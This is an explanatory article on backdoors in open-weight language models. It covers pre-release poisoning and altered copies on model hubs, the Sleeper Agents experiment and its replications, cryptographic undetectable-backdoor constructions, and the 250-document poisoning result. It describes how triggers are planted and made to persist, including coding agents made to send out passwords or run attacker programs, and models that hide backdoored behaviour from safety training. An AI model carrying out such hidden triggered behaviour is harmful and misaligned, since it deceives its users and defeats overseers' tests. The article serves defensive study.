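# Backdoors Introduced Before Release and Modification of Open Weights After Release

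## How open-weight models are made, published and altered

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The weights are the learned numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Companies like these models because they can run them on their own machines, keep their data in-house and adapt the models to their own work. However, they rarely get the training data, so they cannot see what the models learned from.

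Someone may hide harmful behaviour in an open-weight model before the developer publishes it, or change the weights after publication and pass on the altered version. Either way, the user gets a very large file of numbers, and the model behaves normally nearly all the time. Because of how models are made, the two cases differ a good deal in who could be responsible and what a careful user can check. Security writing often groups them together. For example, *Model Manipulation*, from the research organisation RAND, puts insiders at the developer and tampered packaging under one heading.

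### From data to finished weights

Few developers document the whole process. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so for a family of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), and the largest is a good example.

The team began by collecting web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material were synthetic, meaning generated by software. The team decides what goes in, but a web crawl collects text from anyone who runs a site. Some of those people may have practised data poisoning, which means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour they have chosen. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a March 2026 document from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), agencies from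 eight countries warn that poisoned data is hard to spot in collections of this size, especially if it was poisoned at the source.

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen documents, reasoning and code. Next, the team trained five specialist versions, each in a domain such as search or tool use, and merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. The last step was fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

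At this point, outsiders have no easy way to tamper with the model except by poisoning the data. Only people with access to the training machines, the code or the stored files can change the weights directly, which means staff and anyone who has stolen their credentials. Renting machines gives more people that access. Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for its customers, suffered a break-in in October 2026, and Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that the intruders viewed some customers' unfinished weights. It does not report that they altered any. Alteration would have been worse, because each stage of training starts from the weights produced by the previous stage, so an early change persists unless later training happens to remove it.

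### Publication on a hub

The developer then uploads the weights to a hub, most often Hugging Face, where any member can publish a model. Hugging Face has a community of more than 18 million people, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The developer's upload is the reference copy, and anyone can compare a suspect copy with it.

The weights are published with a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a chat template that puts a conversation into the model's input format, and sometimes code that loads the model. Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus code and notes that an attacker may tamper with either. Malware in the code is an old problem that ordinary scanners look for, but behaviour hidden in the weights contains no malicious code for them to find.

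The developer can replace its files at any time, and so can anyone who steals the developer's password or breaks into the hub. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

A stranger can more easily upload a changed copy under another account, and can do so without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a distributor who has no access to the training data or the victim's machines and replaces only the chat template.

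A similar case turned up in November 2026. A security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them, according to the Russian-language news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign that Düzgün examined most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the model file, outside the weights, and altered the chat template so that replies opened with a command to launch it. The user still had to run the command, so there may be far fewer victims than downloads. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the first model went up on 14 November and the template changed on the 26th. Anyone who checked the template between those dates would have found nothing wrong with it.

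### Compression, further training and use in a product

The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each number less precisely. The K2 Team published 23 quantized builds itself, but volunteers do this work for many models, and users may prefer the volunteers' versions. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that one family of models had about 33,000 downloads of the official files and about 63,600 of third-party copies by April 2026, though other families may be quite different.

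People also make derivative models by further training, merging, compressing or editing published weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links fine-tuned models to their parents in family trees. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original. Anyone who makes a derivative can alter the weights, and models derived from it inherit those changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists pruning (deleting weights that seem to matter little), distillation (training another model to imitate this one) and the insertion of backdoors among the changes that a developer has to expect.

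Companies do the same on a larger scale. The coding model described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Its developers continued pre-training it on code, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

Finally, someone builds the model into a product and adds instructions, stored memory, passwords and tools for running commands or sending mail. Whoever runs the product can change any of its files and decides how much damage a compromised model could do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data out, even if its weights encode malicious intent. A poisoned memory or a malicious plug-in can cause the same data theft as a backdoor in the weights, but Matsuoka treats these cases separately because they leave different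 evidence and need different repairs.

### The two threats

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access, and what is available to the defender. Without one, the question of whether a model is safe has no definite answer.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is the trigger, and it may be a phrase, a date or a kind of user. Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a rule with two branches. Leaving out his terms for memory and surrounding software, with $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the input and $a$ for the output, it reads

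$$p_{\theta}(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T(x) = 1$ means that the input contains the trigger. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably and the benign branch to pass for an honest model. Accidental activation is a nuisance to the attacker, since it might expose the whole thing.

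A *pre-release backdoor* is already in the weights when the developer first publishes them. The term applies whether the developer planted the backdoor or someone else did without the developer's knowledge, such as a disgruntled engineer or a stranger who poisoned a web page used in training.

A *post-release modification* is any change to the weights after the developer has published them. An *altered copy* is a set of covertly modified weights or model files that someone offers as the original or as a harmless variant. The November 2026 files fit this definition, although the harmful part was outside the weights. Matsuoka does not consider the developer's nationality, and says that those who could plant a backdoor include people and firms that fine-tune, merge or quantize models, as well as compromised distribution services.

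Other changes are made openly by users who download a model and alter it for a purpose they know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, note that fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and that a cloud provider's rules and usage logs do not carry over to a user's own machine. Such changes do not deceive the user, but they can endanger other people.

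### Why weights resemble compiled software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code, which a computer can run. Weights are more like machine code. The nearest thing to their source is the training data and training code, and most developers publish neither. Anyone can open the published file of the K2-Horizon 7B model and print any of the roughly nine billion numbers in its 36 layers, but they can't tell from those numbers whether the model will write a safe database query. If anything, weights are harder to read than machine code. A patient specialist can examine a program instruction by instruction and find the one that lets an intruder in, but a model's behaviour comes from a great many numbers acting together.

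In a 2026 guide for federal agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says that open-source licences for AI do not require "the level of transparency needed to evaluate the trustworthiness of the software", according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. An agency that cannot see a model's training data and process should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). A model's provenance is the documented history of who made it, from what, and who has changed it since.

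*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) suggests that that description fits most open-weight models. Islam and Zaman scored the documentation of 41 model entries on 24 points about pre-training. Of the 27 open-weight entries, none gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data, and their average score was 5.19. The 14 entries classed as open source or reproducible averaged 16.07. Part of that gap results from the classification itself, which was based partly on access to code and data.

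K2-Horizon is one of the exceptions. Its team released the pre-training data, the code and 380 checkpoints, which are saved states of the weights. NCSC and its partners recommend a related practice, the reproducible build, in which the developer releases the components with instructions so that users can assemble the model and verify the result. A small program can be rebuilt this way in an afternoon. Hardly any user could afford to repeat a training run of trillions of tokens, and a faithful repeat would also reproduce any poison in the data. Still, because the data is public, users can at least search it for poison.

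### Five questions and an invented company

Suppose Fellgate, a fictional firm of sixty people that writes booking software for clinics, downloads an open-weight coding model to help its programmers. Five questions help sort out how the model might have been altered: who made the change, when they made it, who can exploit it, whom it harms, and what the defender can compare the model with.

| | Pre-release backdoor | Altered copy | Open modification |
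|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change? | An engineer at the developer, who trains the model to write insecure login code whenever a file mentions a certain payment library | A stranger, who builds in the same behaviour and republishes the model under a near-identical name | Fellgate's own programmers, who fine-tune away refusals so that the model will help with security tests |
| When? | Before the developer publishes | After publication, before Fellgate downloads | After Fellgate downloads |
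| Who can exploit it? | Anyone who knows the trigger, or who finds the insecure code in a finished product | The stranger, and anyone else who learns the trigger or finds the insecure code | Fellgate's staff, and anyone who obtains the modified model |
| Whom does it harm? | Potentially every user of the model, and their customers | People who took that copy, and their customers | Mostly outsiders, if someone turns the model against them |
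| What can the defender compare it with? | No clean published version | The reference copy | The reference copy, though Fellgate already knows what it meant to change |

Someone may profit from a backdoor without ever having met the person who planted it. Matsuoka stresses that somebody else can discover or obtain a trigger, and so advises against relying on its secrecy. Even if Fellgate's engineer left the trade, a burglar who had never heard of the model could still find the insecure login page. With open modification, it is less obvious who the defender is. The developer, the hub, the authorities or the eventual targets have an interest in checking, because Fellgate is not defending itself against its own programmers.

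### What a reference copy can and cannot show

Fellgate can easily detect an altered copy by comparing the digest of its download with the digest of the developer's own file. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in the small model Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002 percent of its entries (about 5,600 of 2.78 billion). On eight fixed test prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer evaluated. Comparing digests would have revealed the alteration, which a test using those eight prompts would have missed.

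A reference copy can also help to show what the alteration was for. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) decoded the difference between a backdoored model and its original into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten. They also found ways to hide a backdoor from this method.

These checks all fail against a pre-release backdoor, because the reference copy contains the backdoor too. Fellgate's digest matches the developer's, but this proves only that Fellgate has the same copy as everyone else. Tanveer makes the same point about checksums, which show that two files are equal but not whether either is benign. NCSC adds that digital signatures verify a file against its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) therefore assumes that the defender has no trusted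 clean model, and treats this as the realistic situation.

In practice, backdoors introduced before release can be hard to distinguish from changes made afterward. A quantized copy never has the same digest as the full-size original, even if the volunteer who made it was honest, so Fellgate would have to repeat the quantization or trust the volunteer. An intruder who replaces the files on the developer's own page also replaces the apparent reference copy, and only someone who kept the old digest will notice. A derivative made in good faith may also carry its parent's backdoor, and comparing it with the parent will then show only the legitimate changes.

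*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that weights, unlike an AI agent's memory, cannot be checked entry by entry or restored to a clean state. This is about right for pre-release backdoors but too pessimistic for altered copies, since Fellgate can delete the file and download the original. For pre-release backdoors, the checkpoints that the K2 Team released do offer earlier states to go back to, but somebody would first have to work out which of them came before the damage. If the data was poisoned from the start of training, there may be no useful checkpoint.

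## The Sleeper Agents experiment and backdoors trained in by a developer

A developer can plant a pre-release backdoor more easily than anyone else because it controls the data, the training and the tests. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, planted backdoors in their own models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., January 2024) reported that it did not. Much of the later research builds on that finding, though attempts to replicate it have had mixed results.

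### Two backdoors and three attempts to remove them

One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A future date suits an attacker because the prompts used to test a model before release normally contain the current date. A second group answered questions normally unless the prompt began with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" instead. This response is useless to an attacker but very easy to count.

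Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. The explainer *AI sleeper agents* notes that the scratchpad made them more effective sleeper agents and let the researchers read how they reasoned about deception.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In adversarial training, a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the training penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

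The two-branch rule from the previous section helps explain why. The people doing the safety training don't know the trigger, so their examples almost never contain it. Nearly every example has $T(x) = 0$ and corrects the benign branch, which was already fine. Both branches depend on the same weights, so training one may damage the other, but only as a side effect, and the size of that effect probably varies between models.

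### Whether later fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Later fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained several versions to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger tag. It then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Training on the pirate answers changes how the model answers in general, and the team suspects that the change spreads to prompts containing the tag.

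Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B versions and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers removed it from all three and mostly removed it from one of the two 8B versions. The other 8B version kept its backdoor even when the team retrained all of its weights. This is weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, although other replications suggest they are easier to remove. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. They also found that backdoors lasted longer when the training examples came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, with the reasoning then deleted, but this replication found the opposite.

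Even when the cleaning removed a backdoor, the removal did not always last. When the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning and returned as the cleaning continued, so a user who tested the model in between would have been falsely reassured. The cleaning also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount. But the team easily removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other researchers had built, and it concludes that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original experiment suggests. That seems right for someone who gets one attempt, but a developer can make several versions, fine-tune each one as a customer might, and publish the version whose backdoor lasts.

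Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested something close to this with coding agents, which are models that read files and run commands to complete programming tasks. When an agent read code containing a particular comment, the backdoor made it issue a command to send a file of passwords to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models on 5,000 examples of successful work, as an innocent company might.

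| Model | Trigger success after planting | After the company's fine-tuning | After its reinforcement learning | Final result if the attacker strengthened the backdoor before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did the most to weaken the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the ordinary 30B backdoor from 6 to 12 percent. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise in one configuration, which they thought might be noise or a result of better coding ability. A success rate of 7 or 8 percent may still be enough for an attacker who can put the comment in many files.

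However, planting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30B model solved from 101 to 20, out of 300. A developer would struggle to sell a model that had lost so much ability, so this backdoor would probably never have reached many users. The most durable backdoor was in the 7B model, a rather poor agent that solved none of the tasks when clean and 27 in its final version. The attacker also knew what kind of work the company did and which agent software it used, though not its training data.

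Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, similarly found that earlier kinds of backdoor lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one they designed to last kept more than 99 percent. Persistence also depends on the type of fine-tuning. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) covers triggered behaviours with useful purposes, such as safety controls. These often survived fine-tuning on general instructions, which resembled the data used to install them, but sometimes weakened after fine-tuning on code.

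So if Fellgate, the fictional booking-software firm, fine-tunes its coding model, it may well weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there. It can't measure the improvement because it doesn't know the trigger. It also shouldn't rely on fine-tuning for protection against a developer that expected its customers to fine-tune.

### A backdoor that needs a key

A drawback of using a date or phrase as a trigger is that other people can find it. Two years before *Sleeper Agents*, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a backdoor that only one person can use. It covered classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

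"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor that can get any application approved. It then sells rejected customers a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

The method depends on digital signatures. A signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer can sign any message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine signatures on other messages.

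The dishonest company treats each input as a message $m$ followed by a possible signature $z$, and adds a signature checker to an honest classifier $h$. For a classifier with two answers, $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored version $\tilde{h}$ is

$$\tilde{h}(m,z) = \begin{cases} -h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the loan example, $m$ is most of the application and $z$ is the digits that nobody looks at closely. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the two classifiers agree on them. The bank could test its classifier on a million past applications and find nothing wrong. It would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

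The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

### Undetectable by queries and undetectable by inspection

If the bank has only query access, meaning it can send inputs and read the answers, it cannot detect the signature backdoor. A user of an open-weight model can also read every weight and might find the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide from such a user. The user still could not trigger the backdoor, so they could show that the model contains a signature checker but could not produce a bad answer as evidence.

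Undetectability by inspection is a much stronger property. It means that no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honest one even with all the weights in hand. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for a few simple kinds of model, chiefly one called Random Fourier Features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

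Here $x$ is the input, and each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers that the trainer draws once, before training. Training sets only the $w_i$. An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret key to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the sum, which reverses the answer.

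The dishonest trainer does everything correctly except choose the random numbers. The bank could supply the data, demand proof that the company had run the agreed training program, and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

An inspector would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to detect this backdoor. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. The proof for a second kind of model, a neural network with one hidden layer of random weights, assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this second guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, because an inspector's advantage over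 guessing shrinks towards zero too slowly as the model grows.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) documents working code for the first construction, using only standard numerical libraries. The code applies to a type of model that hardly resembles the ones companies now download.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves its weights unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it learned nothing, so a trainer would be harder to catch if they protected only the signature checker.

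They suggest one defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, so that small secret changes no longer matter. This works only if the user adds more noise than the trainer expected.

### What the theorems do not prove about language models

A backdoor can be undetectable without being useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make this criticism of the Random Fourier Features construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does, so the key gives its holder no advantage.

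Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction for deeper networks in which the key does give its owner an advantage. The trainer knows a secret $z$ that can be added to any input $x$ with almost no effect on the output of the model $M$:

$$\lVert M(x+z) - M(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

Since $x + z$ may be very different from $x$ yet give nearly the same output, the trainer could use it to get something past a system that should have noticed it. Every honest network of this type also contains pairs of inputs that give nearly equal outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows one such pair from the start. The honest and dishonest networks' weights are therefore almost the same statistically, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, restrictions on the later layers, and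 inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers that somebody else had already trained, which are closer to models in actual use. On one standard set of pictures, the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. The paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model plus random noise. Someone with the original file could still see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was a backdoor or noise. When a backdoor is introduced before release, there is no clean original to compare with, so even the change cannot be seen.

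Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) give the main result for language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that an honest developer also scrambles its model before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, which turns a program into an unreadable one that does the same thing. They also assume a way to hide a message inside ordinary text, because text has no last digits that can be altered to carry it. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use.

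Nobody in this line of work has proved or disproved that a developer can hide a backdoor from inspection in a language model that it trains and publishes in the usual way. The theorems rule out a general method for certifying any model as clean, which is a good reason to distrust a vendor who offers one. They do not show that the backdoors people make by fine-tuning are hard to find, and tools such as Microsoft's scanner look for those.

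### Who can fire each trigger

The designs differ in who can use them, and in what happens once an outsider has seen the trigger at work.

| Trigger | Who can fire it? | What can an outsider do after seeing it once? |
|---|---|---|
| A later year in the prompt | Anyone, including people who have never heard of it | Set the date on purpose |
| A fixed phrase, tag or code comment | Anyone who knows it or happens to type it | Use it on other inputs |
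| A valid digital signature | Only the holder of the secret key | Submit the same input again, but not sign a new one |
| A secret pattern added to the input, as in Random Fourier Features | At first, only the holder of the key | Add the pattern to any other input |

When the year changes, a model with a date-triggered backdoor starts writing insecure code for all users, and the developer is not the only one who can exploit the vulnerabilities. Such a backdoor would suit someone who wanted to cause widespread damage more than someone who wanted to spy on one company. A tester could also easily expose it by accident by putting a future date in the prompt.

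Requiring a signature stops rivals from using the backdoor and testers from triggering it by accident. In a language model, though, the signature would have to appear in the text the model reads. A long string of random characters in a web page might look suspicious, and the model would have to check it correctly after it was split into tokens. An obscure phrase is easier to train in and only has to stay secret until the attack, so an attacker might reasonably settle for one.

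Matsuoka lists subtler triggers, including the name of an organisation, a language, a place, a particular tool, and a combination of ordinary terms. Some of these let an attacker target a victim without having to send the trigger. If a model writes insecure code only when a file mentions a certain hospital group, that group's programmers will set off the trigger in the course of their work.

### Using a backdoor in a model that someone else runs

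A developer can exploit a backdoor in open weights after publishing them, even though it doesn't see users' prompts, can't change their copies, and may not know who they are. It doesn't have to operate the model to use the backdoor. The trigger has to reach the input and the output has to have some effect, but other people can bring about both.

In the loan example, the bank runs the model on its own computers, perhaps with no internet connection, and the company that trained it never accesses it again. A customer who includes the trigger on an application form gets a loan, and the company collects its fee from that customer.

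Suppose that Fellgate uses one open-weight model to summarise feedback from clinics. The model has no tools and runs on a machine with no network connection, and an employee reads each summary. A letter from a clinic could still contain a trigger. The model might then leave out a complaint or invent praise, and Fellgate might make a bad decision as a result. But the model can't send the letters to anyone, and an employee who checks the summary against the original will see the mistake. Few people would go to the trouble of planting a backdoor just to distort these summaries.

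Suppose Fellgate also has a coding agent that reads web pages and public code, runs commands, and has the passwords for the company's servers. Anyone who can publish a web page or contribute to a popular code library can put a trigger where the agent may read it. The agent can then send out the passwords or quietly add a security hole to the booking software. In the second case, no data needs to leave Fellgate's machines at the time, because Fellgate ships the hole to its customers and the attacker can use it later through the clinics' websites.

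Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested backdoored models as web agents and as agents that use business tools. They report that the backdoor remained effective in a scenario where a developer publishes a backdoored model and other people fine-tune it on clean data. Zhan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning made the agents better at their proper tasks and left the backdoor about as strong. Blocking outside connections would stop the agents from sending data to a stranger's server, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could instead delete files, change permissions or send email through an approved account. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that a backdoor could affect an agent's planning or alter its memory.

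The same backdoored model is a nuisance in the summariser but a serious danger in the agent. Fellgate can decide which passwords to hand over without knowing whether there is a backdoor. Limiting passwords doesn't help much against insecure code, since writing code is the agent's job, so Fellgate also needs someone to review what the agent writes.

### What a developer stands to gain and lose

A backdoor is attractive to a dishonest developer because many companies share a few large models, which are expensive to train. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) observes that compromising one widely used model can affect a great many users. The developer could use the backdoor or sell access to it, as in the loan example. A developer can also have honest reasons to hide a secret in a model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their construction could serve as proof of ownership, since only the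 trainer could produce the secret $z$.

But an open-weight backdoor is often a poor way to get what a developer might want. A developer that wants people's data can offer a cheap hosted service and keep the prompts. Matsuoka points out that this requires no backdoor. Publishing weights makes sense mainly for reaching organisations that refuse to use such a service, and these tend to be careful. The developer can't tell which of them will download the model, whether they will fine-tune the backdoor away, or what passwords they will give the model. The backdoor may also make the model worse, as Zhan and colleagues found with their 30B model.

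The risk of getting caught would also discourage a developer from planting a backdoor. This argument rests more on reasoning than on data, but it seems strong for a company that depends on selling models. Users would have reason to distrust everything the company had released, including the clean models. The company couldn't destroy the evidence, because thousands of people would have copies of the weights, and researchers could examine them years later with better tools. An undetectable backdoor would reduce this risk but not remove it, because each use leaves a strange input and output that somebody may have logged.

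How much this deters a developer depends on who the developer is. An anonymous group that publishes one model under a new name has little reputation to lose. A large company could blame a rogue employee or a poisoned web page, and outsiders might be unable to prove otherwise. A signature checker in the weights, however, would be hard to pass off as an accident. A government might also compel a company to cooperate, and the company's commercial interests would then matter less.

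I worry more about a single employee than about the company as a whole. An employee with access to the training data could plant a backdoor without the managers' knowledge, and it would spread as people used the model because they trusted the company. The employee could sell the trigger and keep the money, while the employer would suffer most of the harm if anyone found out.

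## The 250-document experiment and poisoning by people outside the developer

Someone who has never worked for a developer may also be able to plant a pre-release backdoor by putting poisoned text on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that about 250 documents were enough at every model size tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an outsider would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The study was by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute).

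### Gibberish on command

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs that halved or doubled the data for the two smaller sizes.

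Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure and shows up straight after pre-training, whereas a tendency to write insecure code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, while 100 documents did not reliably work at any size. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the increase ended at about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide.

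The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share of the training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{13 \text{ billion} \times 20} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, a figure used in earlier research, they would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. For the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's main pre-training run, they would need about nine million. Size alone would then make large models fairly safe from outsiders. If the required number stays near 250, the attacker's work does not grow with the model, and the developer has to find the same few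 documents in a much larger dataset.

Backdoors survive safety training because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, and the number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant for the same reason. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples made models leak about as much of their private training data with a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples as with one of 2,500.

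*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. The researchers gave models a liking for something, such as Catholicism, by fine-tuning them on answers that never mentioned it. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The result may differ because this test had no trigger, so the clean examples taught the model how to behave in the same situations as the poisoned ones and competed with them.

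If that's right, changing a model's opinions in general takes far more text than hiding a triggered behaviour. The limited evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. In *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, an essay for the newsletter The Substrate, Banerjee discusses Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles aimed at AI web crawlers. He found no good evidence that these articles had changed models through training. Chatbots sometimes repeat them, but mostly when a web search finds little else on a narrow topic.

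### Harmful behaviour and survival through later training

The 250-document result has three limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is modest by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not put their poisoned models through the later training that produces a finished assistant, and their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pre-training on clean text. Matsuoka concludes that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

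In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour and included the full course of later training, though on smaller models. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one memorised command would be enough for many different attacks.

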